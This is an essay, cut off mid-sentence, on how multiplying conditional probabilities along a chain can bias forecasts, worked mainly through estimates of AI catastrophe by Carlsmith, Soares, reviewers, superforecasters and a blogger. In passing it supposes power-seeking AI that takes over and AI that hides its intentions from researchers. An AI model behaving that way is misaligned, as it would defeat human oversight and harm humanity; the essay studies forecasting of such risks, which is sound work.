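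*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a later study from the same company, found instead that the same type of correction made GPT-5.1's Brier score 1.7 percent worse. The studies used different models, questions and forecasting methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that no standard correction works for every model.

Other tests also found errors in different directions. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested models on questions from the prediction market Kalshi whose answers became known only after the models' training. Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, report that Nel's models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions, and that most did worse than if they had given the base rate. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), one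 model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, another prediction market, but underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of statistics.

Language models don't always avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that o3 often gave probabilities below 10 percent or above 90 percent, and was almost always right when it did. This doesn't show whether its 95 percent forecasts should have been 99 percent.

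A forecaster can have an excellent Brier score and still be too cautious for long chains. If an event has a 99 percent chance, forecasting 95 percent instead of 99 worsens the expected score by only 0.0016. Alur and colleagues got their largest gains from forecasts between 60 and 80 percent, where there was more room to improve. In a chain of twelve steps, however, changing each probability from 95 to 99 percent raises the product from 54 to 89 percent.

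### Counting the same doubt at every step

People often avoid near-certain probabilities because they doubt their whole understanding of a subject. That doubt is a good reason to be less sure of the outcome, but applying it to every step can make the final probability too low.

Suppose a baker wants to open a shop abroad, and her plan has ten steps. If she understands how business works there, each step has a 99 percent chance. But there is a 10 percent chance that she doesn't, and then each step has only a 50 percent chance. Her chance of opening the shop is:

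0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 81 percent

Suppose a plan would have a 90 percent chance of success if you weren't wrong about everything. If there is a 10 percent chance that you are, the plan still has at least an 81 percent chance of success, even if being wrong means it is certain to fail.

Each step has a 94.1 percent chance on its own, and multiplying ten of these chances gives 54 percent. If she instead lowers every 99 percent to 89 percent to be safe, she gets 31 percent. In both cases she counts the same doubt ten times.

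The correct conditional probabilities do include the doubt about whether she understands the country, but that doubt shrinks with each success. The probability is 94.1 percent for the first step, 96.4 for the second, 97.6 for the third and 99.0 for the tenth, when nine successes have made a misunderstanding very unlikely.

Some doubts don't shrink from one step to the next. If each step depends on a different official whom she has never met, and one official's behaviour isn't evidence of how the next will behave, she should allow for a difficult official each time.

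Doubt can also enter a chain through a category for anything else that might go wrong. One reader of Jeff Kaufman's cryonics chain disagreed most with his estimates for these "other" failures, which the reader thought were too large. Kaufman replied that in a newer version he had removed the steps he thought very likely to succeed. He had also cut most of the probability of "other" failures, after discussions made him more confident that his list was complete. Removing near-certain steps avoids writing 99 percent many times, but their small risks can add up. A forecaster who removes twenty steps at 99 percent should replace them with a single step, because there is an 18 percent chance that at least one of them fails.

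Doubt about the whole model should also make people less sure of the very small probability that a chain produces. Suppose a chain gives 0.1 percent, but there is a 10 percent chance that its author has misunderstood the problem. If the author has, the outcome has a 20 percent chance. The overall estimate should then be about 2 percent, about twenty times the chain's answer.

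## How do alternative routes, and the choice of which outcome to break up, change an estimate?

A chain gives the probability that an outcome happens in one particular way. If the listed steps are together enough to produce the outcome, its full probability is:

P(outcome) = P(all the listed steps happen) + P(the outcome happens although a listed step fails)

The equation is exact no matter how the steps depend on one another. A chain supplies only the first term, and the other term can't be negative. So if a chain's conditional probabilities are correct, their product is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome.

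Suppose a village wants a doctor. The council plans to find a building, win a grant, advertise the job and persuade someone to take it, and the conditional probabilities of these steps multiply to 5 percent. If the plan fails, there is still a 10 percent chance that the village gets a doctor, perhaps because a practice in the next town opens a branch. The village's chance is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5 percent

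That is nearly three times the chain's estimate, although every number in the chain was right. Other routes raise the estimate most when the chain's probability is low. The traveller's taxi got her to the meeting on a quarter of the mornings when a train was late, which raised her chance from 68 to 76 percent. If the village also had a one-in-four chance of succeeding some other way when the chain failed, its total would rise from 5 to 29 percent.

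Some models of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of human control, include more than one route. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses this formula:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that someone builds transformative AI, and p₂ is the probability that it then takes over. The takeover can end in disaster by two routes, with probabilities p₃ and p₄. Humanity is safe only if the AI is well aligned (its goals fit human interests) and willing to accept correction. If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the first route contributes 12.5 percentage points and the second 6.25.

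Even this formula leaves out catastrophes that don't involve an AI takeover. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add a separate term for permanent losses that happen without any sudden disaster, such as people gradually giving up their influence over society. They note that omitting this term means assuming it is zero.

How much other routes add to an estimate is a matter of judgement. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all his premises are true. He later wrote that other routes probably made up less than half of the total risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, which would keep that total below 10 percent. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, got 30 percent from Carlsmith's premises and put the chance of any existential catastrophe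 caused by AI at 35 to 40 percent, so other routes add 5 to 10 percentage points to his estimate.

### How easily do people overlook other routes?

Gwern's essay *Technology Forecasting* argues that critics of new technologies often find one step that looks impossible and conclude that the goal is too. But engineers may be able to replace the step or do without it. The Manhattan Project tried several methods of producing material for an atomic bomb at the same time, and only one had to work. Gwern also criticises a hypothetical chain against cryonics that gives a 10 percent chance to each step, including dying in a hospital and the storage company staying solvent. People can die elsewhere and still be frozen, and their bodies may stay frozen even if the company goes bankrupt.

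Most of Gwern's examples are technologies that eventually worked, so they can't show how often another route rescues a failing project. Some goals also depend on a step that has no substitute. Gwern compares two ways of producing human genomes with chosen traits. Scientists could build a genome from scratch by many methods. Selecting embryos over many generations in the laboratory, however, requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective way to do that. A chain of probabilities is therefore a reasonable model for embryo selection.

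Silver's chain of probabilities for Trump's nomination left out the possibility that Trump would win without first collecting a majority of delegates. Missing routes therefore had some effect on the forecast, though Yudkowsky did not think they were critical.

In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. People were quite insensitive to what the diagrams left out, and they judged a category more important when the researchers presented it as two separate categories.

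### Can a list of routes make an estimate too high?

A forecaster who goes looking for other routes can make the opposite mistake. Suppose an outcome happens if any one of n things happens, and each has an independent 50 percent chance. The outcome fails only if all n of them fail, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so its own probability is:

1 − 1/2ⁿ = (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ

| Items on the list | All must happen, 50% each | One is enough, 50% each | One is enough, 20% each | One is enough, 5% each |
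|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 49% | 14% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% | 74% | 26% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 99.98% | 93% | 46% |

Some critics describe a reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone who wants an outcome to look likely lists many ways for it to happen and gives each a modest probability. If six ways each have a 5 percent chance, estimating each at 20 percent raises the estimated chance that at least one happens from 26 to 74 percent. People rarely do this calculation explicitly. More often they say that something could happen in many ways, and their listeners conclude that it is likely.

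The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent. A shared factor lowers the chance that at least one of them works, as it lowered Trump's chance of winning at least one of three similar states. To allow for this, the forecaster has to estimate the probability of each route assuming that all the earlier ones have failed.

*AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that a forecaster can describe any event either as several things that must all happen or as several things of which one is enough. Neither form of argument is wrong in itself, and the estimate depends on how probable the individual items are.

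The same post uses both forms to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. For the first AGI project, its author multiplies the chances that the system would have a reason to seize power if misaligned, that its developers fail to align it, that it gets access to real-world resources, and that it is powerful enough to succeed:

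0.35 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 5.25 percent

But the world will probably build many such systems, and one failure could be enough, so the author's overall estimate is about 25 percent. Five or six independent projects with the same risk would give about that figure. The author expects far more projects, but also expects their outcomes to be highly correlated and the later ones to be safer.

### Survival as a chain

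Nate Soares of MIRI objected that Carlsmith had broken up catastrophe into things that must all happen, but had not done the same for survival. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gives an example of a survival chain. To survive until 2070, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these conditions 50, 75 and 60 percent:

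0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5 percent

Soares doesn't hold these numbers himself. They show how cautious-looking estimates can make survival seem unlikely, just as they can make catastrophe seem unlikely.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three conditions. It could survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a less competent research community might still solve an easy problem. Soares's chain left out the chance that humanity survives when at least one condition fails. If that chance is 30 percent, humanity's total chance of surviving is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30 ≈ 46 percent.

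Restating the survival chain in terms of failure gives three ways to fail, but they make catastrophe likely only if each would be close to fatal by itself. Someone who believes each would be has to explain, for example, why having only 15 years would make competent researchers fail even at an easy problem.

Soares later published a much longer list of things that have to go right in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), and put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent. He expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy, and he agreed that the items are correlated and that the chance of survival is higher than their product. If humanity is far more competent than he thinks, it may solve most of the problems together. Adding problems to the list therefore can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he has underestimated humanity's competence that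 much.

Soares considers that chance small, partly because the US government responded so badly to COVID-19. His pessimism therefore depends more on his view of human competence than on the length of his list. One government's response to a pandemic is limited evidence about how the world would respond to AI. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* also objects that some items on the list have already happened, or are more than 95 percent likely if the others go well.

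In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) also start from survival, but they look for conditions that would each be enough for humanity to survive. Scientific obstacles could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI arrives, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that would. The probability of destruction is the product of the chances that each protection fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

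Cappelen and colleagues think this approach puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, because they have to explain how humanity survives. But if everyone chooses middling probabilities, the estimated risk is low, which supports those people's view. If four protections each have a 50 percent chance of failing, the chance that all four fail and humanity is destroyed is 6 percent. That chance rises to 66 percent if each protection is 90 percent likely to fail.

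The product is also too high if humanity could survive in some way that isn't on the list. *The Most Common Bad Argument In These Parts* describes "exhaustive free association", the habit of ruling out every possibility you can think of and then treating the question as settled. Cappelen and colleagues do consider some odder possibilities, such as several hostile AI systems keeping one another in check, but count most of them as special cases of the four ways on their list.

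### Avoiding catastrophe or reaching safety

The probabilities of an outcome and its opposite must add up to 100 percent, but people's estimates can depend on which one they see in detail. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler found that people judge an outcome more probable when they see it broken into specific possibilities, and less probable when they see the alternative broken up instead. Listing ways for AI to destroy humanity could therefore raise a reader's estimate of the risk, while listing ways to survive could lower it.

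Lifland raised a related problem with Carlsmith's report. He thought people should consider AI the way players often consider a strategy game, by thinking about how to reach a position from which they will probably win. Readers asked about catastrophe tend to imagine one AI system and consider whether it would disempower humanity, but readers asked about lasting safety have to consider whether the world can reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 3 percent chance of deploying one, there would be a 46 percent chance that at least one of them did. Some steps in a catastrophe chain might then deserve very high probabilities, which Lifland thought readers would be reluctant to give.

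Carlsmith answered that the chance of reaching a nearly ideal future was too broad a question for his report, because it also depends on misuse of AI, risks unrelated to AI, and whether the future turns out merely mediocre. Lifland agreed that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent catastrophe.

But the world could also reach 2070 with neither lasting safety nor catastrophe, still exposed to the danger. So a forecaster who gives lasting safety by then a 40 percent chance can't conclude that catastrophe has a 60 percent chance.

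### Two dozen problems at 95 percent each

In a fictional dialogue about AI, a pessimist named Doomimir argues that two dozen things might change when AI systems become too powerful for people to correct. He says developers would have to handle every change correctly on the first try, which he considers beyond human ability.

Simplicia, the optimist, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If developers have a 95 percent chance of handling each change, and the changes are independent, their chance of handling all 24 is:

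0.95²⁴ ≈ 29 percent

To reach 90 percent, they would need about 99.6 percent for each change. Simplicia points out that someone could have used the same argument against programs that turn text into pictures, which exist. Those programs had to learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together, but these were not separate chances to fail. Doomimir calls the question stupid and never answers it.

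Simplicia is right that the number of problems proves little without some idea of how they are related, but she hasn't shown that they are. If the 24 changes are independent, 29 percent is correct. The developers' record could provide some evidence. A team that keeps catching problems before they do harm will probably catch the next one too. Fixing problems only afterwards gives little reason to expect success when the first failure is fatal.

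### Writing a chain for each side

Soares suggests that a forecaster who has written a chain of probabilities for catastrophe should also write one for survival, then reconcile the two. Restating the first chain as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe isn't enough, because that only turns Carlsmith's 5 percent chance of catastrophe into a 95 percent chance of avoiding it, which is the same estimate.

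Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but warned that some outcomes really are more like chains than others. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. This requires several unlikely things to happen, while avoiding it requires nothing special.

A forecaster may find both AI chains plausible. Suppose she accepts Carlsmith's 5 percent for catastrophe and the 22.5 percent for survival from Soares's example, and believes that the three survival conditions would be enough. If the two figures had added up to more than 100 percent, at least one would have to be wrong. Instead, they leave 72.5 percent for futures in which neither chain holds in full. For example, researchers might have only ten years to prepare, but nobody deploys a dangerous system.

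Before looking at these futures, the forecaster knows only that the chance of catastrophe is between 5 and 77.5 percent. If a fifth of them end in catastrophe, the total chance is 19.5 percent. The total stays below 10 percent only if fewer than 7 percent of them do.

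## Is Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe too low for this reason?

Joe Carlsmith published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in April 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. He broke one kind of AI catastrophe into six steps, which he called premises, and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The AI systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people.

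| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Probability of every premise so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
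| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5 percent and said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

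He was unsure of all these numbers. His original estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. To reach 40 percent, the six premises in the table would only need to average 86 percent (the geometric mean) instead of 61 percent.

### What Carlsmith said about using many premises

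Carlsmith cited Yudkowsky's post on the multiple-stage fallacy and repeated its warnings about dependence between steps and about people's reluctance to give very high probabilities. He also accepted that other routes to catastrophe make his product a lower bound. But he pointed out that a short argument or a direct estimate can hide how many things have to happen. Bias in multiplying the probabilities of stages therefore doesn't show that these other methods are better.

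As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65 percent to the systems becoming feasible, 35 percent to safe versions being much harder to build, and 20 percent to the unsafe ones causing a catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6 percent. The shorter version doesn't require strong incentives or a trillion dollars of damage, so its probability should be at least as high as the longer version's 5.1 percent. It is slightly lower, but the difference is too small to matter. The close agreement isn't strong evidence for 5 percent, because Carlsmith had tried to make the two versions consistent and admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of six premises.

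A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5 percent chance of disaster means 95 percent confidence that there won't be one before 2070, which the commenter thought was far too confident. Whether it is too confident depends on the evidence, since for most specific disasters we should be more than 95 percent confident that they won't happen. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Carlsmith wrote that he didn't think the solution to multiple-stage fallacies was to stop breaking claims into parts.

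### Soares's critique

Nate Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that this method tends to give answers that are much too low. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around one half, so n steps will give around 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, 4.4 percent. Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

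The coincidence proves little, because Carlsmith gave reasons for his numbers and none of them was 50 percent. If he had chosen middling probabilities out of habit in both versions of his argument, the shorter one should have come out near 12.5 percent. It didn't, although this is a weak test because he had adjusted the two versions to agree.

Soares also argued that forecasters should become more confident as they move down the list, just as the tennis player's chances rise from match to match. The future usually surprises forecasters, so if the first one or two steps that somebody named in advance do happen, that person's reasoning was probably at least partly right, and some underlying cause is probably favouring the later steps too. By the end, Soares thought, the conditional probabilities should be so high that splitting the steps further would hardly lower the product.

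His own numbers for the three-premise version were 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He then guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower answer, and tried it:

0.85 × 1.00 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 1.00 ≈ 69 percent

Soares took the difference as a sign that he was still making the mistake himself, and said his real estimate was above 77 percent. But this was one person's quick test of something he already believed, and he rounded his numbers to the nearest 5 percentage points. If he would have written 97.5 percent instead of 95 without rounding, the longer version would have given 73 percent, and about half of the difference would have disappeared.

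### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answered that some arguments do depend on several separate conditions, and that a good list of premises shows how many. He thought this one depended on at least three: advanced AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be difficult, and people have to fail at it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for different reasons. He therefore denied stretching the argument into more premises to lower the estimate. As the previous section described, he also doubted that his premises missed many routes to catastrophe.

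If a hidden cause links several steps, Carlsmith would make that cause a premise. In Silver's forecast, the premise could have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner. The forecaster would still have to add the chance that Trump wasn't one and won anyway.

The same method works for AI. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the pessimists are broadly right about how advanced AI behaves, and use these invented probabilities for the three middle premises:

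| | Pessimists are right | Pessimists are wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Unsafe systems do over $1 trillion of damage | 85% | 45% | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 65% | 15% | 40% |
| All three | 33% | 1.4% | 17% |

The average probability for each premise matches Carlsmith's, and multiplying these averages gives 10 percent. Allowing for the shared factor gives 17 percent. To get 17 percent by multiplying a chain of probabilities, a forecaster would have to use conditional probabilities of 40, 75 and 57.5 percent.

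Carlsmith meant his 65 and 40 percent to be conditional on the earlier premises, and his explanations suggest that they were, at least in part. He wrote that assuming those premises raises the chance of a trillion dollars of damage "a lot", and that the situation would look dire once such damage had happened. It is still unclear whether he raised the numbers enough.

Carlsmith agreed with Soares that underlying causes could link the premises, and suggested very rapid AI progress, general incompetence in society, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. He saw little connection in the world between how hard it is to make AI safe, when it arrives, and how well society responds. But steps can be dependent without affecting each other, like the tennis player's wins. Someone who learns that Yudkowsky was right about one premise has a reason to trust him on the next.

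Carlsmith conceded the most on the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a permanent loss of power. Soares thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to do that much damage but not capable enough to kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been considering a higher probability for this step for that reason. Raising it from 40 to 60 percent would bring the total to 7.7 percent, and raising it to 80 percent would bring the total to 10.3 percent.

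There is also a reason to lower it. A disaster on that scale would show the systems are dangerous, but would also frighten people into acting. Carlsmith imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. He expected governments to respond with research bans and perhaps threats to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares accepted that this might be enough, but thought an accident of that size was too unlikely to rely on. He called COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments wouldn't even stop experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but pointed out that much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had turned countries against nuclear power.

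### What other people answered

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The reviewers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and the philosopher David Thorstad. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports the superforecasters' median answers as of May 2023.

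| | Carlsmith | Soares | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 77% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safety much harder | 40% | 90% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 90% | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 95% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% | 5% |
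| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 98% | 75% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | over 77% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Four other reviewers gave overall estimates of 3.5, 9, 12 and 30 percent. If listing six premises pushed everyone towards 1.6 percent, these estimates should have been much closer together. People using the format can still disagree, though it could lower everyone's estimate by some amount.

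A better test is to compare the product of each person's probabilities with the estimate that person would have given directly. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that his 0.4 percent had surprised him, and that he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He thought the number of premises might have lowered his answer, and Carlsmith was sympathetic to that explanation. Kokotajlo also said that his real view was more pessimistic than his product, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy.

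In his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel had found it hard to judge the damage and the loss of power separately. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a financial crash, a pandemic or political unrest, and some of these would be much stronger signs than others that AI might take over. He would rather have estimated the loss of power directly.

One reader of the reviews suggested that people should be less afraid of giving a premise a probability of 100 percent, because this is no bolder than leaving the premise out. A critic could add dozens of conditions, such as that no freak physical event destroys the universe first, and lower the estimate by giving each one 99 percent.

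Twenty-one superforecasters first answered alone, in September 2022. Most gave an overall probability that matched the product of their six numbers. Three gave one clearly higher than the product: 5 percent instead of 2.8, 15 percent instead of 0.4, and 5 percent instead of less than 0.01. One gave a lower one, 12 percent instead of 16. In the two most extreme cases, the overall estimate was the same as the number the forecaster had given for the step in which humanity loses power. These two forecasters may have judged that step without assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and then multiplied by the earlier steps anyway.

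The gap between 0.2 and 1 percent in the table is harder to interpret, because multiplying the medians for six questions doesn't give any one person's answer. The superforecasters also estimated that if someone builds artificial general intelligence by 2070, there is a 6 percent chance that loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. That is higher than their estimate from the six premises, but it covers another 130 years and doesn't require a trillion dollars of damage first.

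All these comparisons treat a direct estimate as the standard, but people's direct estimates of compound events are often too high. Garfinkel's 0.4 percent could therefore be more accurate than his "couple of percent".

### How much of the disagreement comes from the method?

Dependence between the premises can't explain most of the difference between Carlsmith and Soares. Even if Carlsmith made the worst version of the mistake, and all six of his numbers were really marginal probabilities, the chance that all six premises are true would be at most 40 percent, the probability of the least likely one (the upper Fréchet bound). Soares's estimates of 69 and 77 percent are far above this limit, so he must also disagree with Carlsmith about some of the premises taken alone.

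Carlsmith and Soares differ most on whether safety is much harder to achieve (40 percent against 90) and whether the damage grows into a permanent loss of power (40 against 95). Replacing just these two numbers with Soares's raises Carlsmith's product from 5 to 27 percent.

Carlsmith explained the gap in a similar way. He was somewhat more optimistic than Soares about many things, including how hard it is to make AI safe, how suddenly AI will improve and how competently people will react. He therefore thought there was a substantial chance that premises Soares considered more than 90 percent likely were false, and these differences added up. The superforecasters' overall estimate was lower than Carlsmith's. They thought the first three premises were more likely than he did, but they gave only a 5 percent chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power.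 Multiplying can't explain that 5 percent, because it is their answer to a single question.

Other routes to catastrophe could raise the total above the Fréchet bound, but neither Soares's 69 nor his 77 percent includes them.

### What did the 80 percent mean?

In 2025 Yudkowsky criticised Carlsmith's estimate again, in the comments on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. He said it gave only an 80 percent chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI, meaning AI that makes and carries out plans. Other commenters pointed out that the 80 percent was Carlsmith's probability of strong incentives to build a narrower class of systems than agentic AI in general. Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

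The commenters still disagreed about whether 80 percent was reasonable. One thought that people were already trying to build such systems and offered to bet on it, using spending of $1 billion a year as the test for strong incentives. Another put the premise at 90 or perhaps 95 percent. This commenter argued that by the time companies can build systems that fit Carlsmith's definition, they might prefer another kind of AI that narrowly falls outside it. Such a system might do the same work without an accurate understanding of how to gain power over people.

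Carlsmith had a similar reason for leaving a 20 percent chance that the premise was false. He thought collections of specialised programs might do most of the useful work. But he didn't specify how strong the incentives had to be, so two people could give this premise very different probabilities without disagreeing about the future.

The commenter who corrected Yudkowsky agreed with him that Carlsmith's estimate suffered from the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that AI could take over even without strong incentives to build these systems. This objection is more about the estimate leaving out a path to takeover than about its 80 percent probability for those incentives. Raising the 80 percent to 100 would only increase the total from 5.1 to 6.4 percent.

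### What if the first two premises are true?

A reader in 2026 may consider it almost certain that the systems will be feasible by 2070 and that companies will have strong incentives to build them. Setting both probabilities to 1 leaves:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9 percent

This nearly doubles Carlsmith's original estimate without changing his views about safety or about society's response.

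The other four numbers may also need to change, depending on what the reader has learned. Carlsmith estimated them on the assumption that the first two premises were true, so learning only that those premises are true is no reason to raise the estimates. Doing so would count the same evidence twice.

But the reader would also learn when the systems arrived. Carlsmith's 40 percent for safety being much harder covers every date up to 2070, and he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress. Suppose the 40 percent is an average of 55 percent for early arrival and 25 percent for late arrival, with each equally likely. Early arrival would then raise the chance of catastrophe from 9.9 percent to 13.6 percent. Soares would also be much more hopeful if the systems came after 2070. How they arrive matters too. Carlsmith expected researchers to spend years working with increasingly capable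 systems and learning from their failures. If they do, the 40 percent might be too high even for an early date.

The reader might also trust the pessimists more once their first predictions had come true, as Soares argued. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Soares's six numbers are the right ones, and a 90 percent chance that Carlsmith's are. Soares gave the first two premises an 85 percent chance of both being true, and Carlsmith gave them 52 percent. Learning that both are true raises the reader's confidence in Soares's numbers from 10 to 15 percent:

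(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.52) ≈ 0.15

The reader's estimate of catastrophe is then 21 percent. It would have been 17 percent if the reader had kept Soares's weight at 10 percent. The early successes add only 4 percentage points because optimists expected them too. The superforecasters' medians for the first two premises multiply to 72 percent, well above Carlsmith's 52 percent, but their overall estimate was only 1 percent.

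## Is it enough to state that every step is conditional?

Carlsmith meant each of his probabilities to assume that the earlier premises were true, but readers can't tell whether he raised the probabilities enough to account for this. Other people who build chains about AI have also answered the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy by saying that their steps are conditional. This is hard to check because a published chain usually gives one number for each step. A figure of 70 percent could be a careful conditional probability or a guess the author would have made without assuming the earlier steps.

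### Five ways to avoid a catastrophe

In 2025 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. He estimated a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers humanity, which he still considered an insane risk. To get this number, he listed five things that could prevent the catastrophe and estimated how likely each was to work if the earlier ones failed.

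| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that everything so far has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent AI agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near-misses lead people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

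Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. In a passage that Harms quotes, he agrees that people can make this error, but adds that they also make the opposite one, the conjunction fallacy. He says he explicitly assumed at each step that the other protections had failed. He also thinks his chain differs from Silver's, because a candidate who had survived three stages would very probably survive the rest, whereas better methods might still make AI safe after ordinary training had failed.

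Harms replied that forecasters can tell themselves they are conditioning on the earlier steps and still make the mistake. He pointed to a sentence in which Bentham's Bulldog takes "the outside view on each step" and finds considerable uncertainty about many of them. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, without going into its details. Harms objected that anyone who has split an outcome into steps is already considering its details. Forecasters have no similar cases to look up for the step about near-misses, for example, which takes place in a world where people have built superintelligent AI, ordinary training has left it dangerous and better methods haven't helped.

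In Harms's example, a forecaster gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving each year of a century with superintelligent AI, which implies a 63 percent chance of extinction over the century. Every one of those yearly numbers is conditional, since the 99 percent for 2093 assumes that humanity has survived through 2092. But the forecaster picked it without imagining what people would have learned from 67 years of living safely with such AI.

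However, one sentence in a review is weak evidence that all five numbers came from the outside view. Bentham's Bulldog also gave specific reasons for each number. For example, he expects a serious near-miss to frighten people as the Chernobyl disaster did.

### What would the failure of ordinary training reveal?

Bentham's Bulldog gives ordinary training a 70 percent chance of making AI safe, and he gives better methods the same 70 percent if ordinary training fails. The numbers could be equal because he didn't condition the second estimate on that failure, or because two effects cancel out. Better methods should work more often than ordinary ones, but the failure of ordinary ones suggests that the problem is hard.

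An example with invented numbers shows how much a failure could reveal. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that making AI safe is easy and a 25 percent chance that it is hard. Ordinary training fails 10 percent of the time if the problem is easy and 90 percent of the time if it is hard. Its overall chance of failing is then 30 percent, as in the review:

0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.30

Three-quarters of those failures happen when the problem is hard, so a failure raises the probability that the problem is hard from 25 to 75 percent. If better methods fail 10 percent of the time on an easy problem and 50 percent of the time on a hard one, their chance of failing rises from 20 to 40 percent. A forecaster who said 30 percent would have conditioned on the failure but made only half the necessary adjustment.

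The chance that near-misses save humanity could depend on the same thing. AI that stays dangerous after researchers have tried their best methods may also be good at hiding what it intends to do. Suppose that the failure of ordinary training shows the problem to be so hard that better methods and near-misses each have a 60 percent chance of failing, instead of 30 and 40 percent. These inputs are only illustrative. The product becomes:

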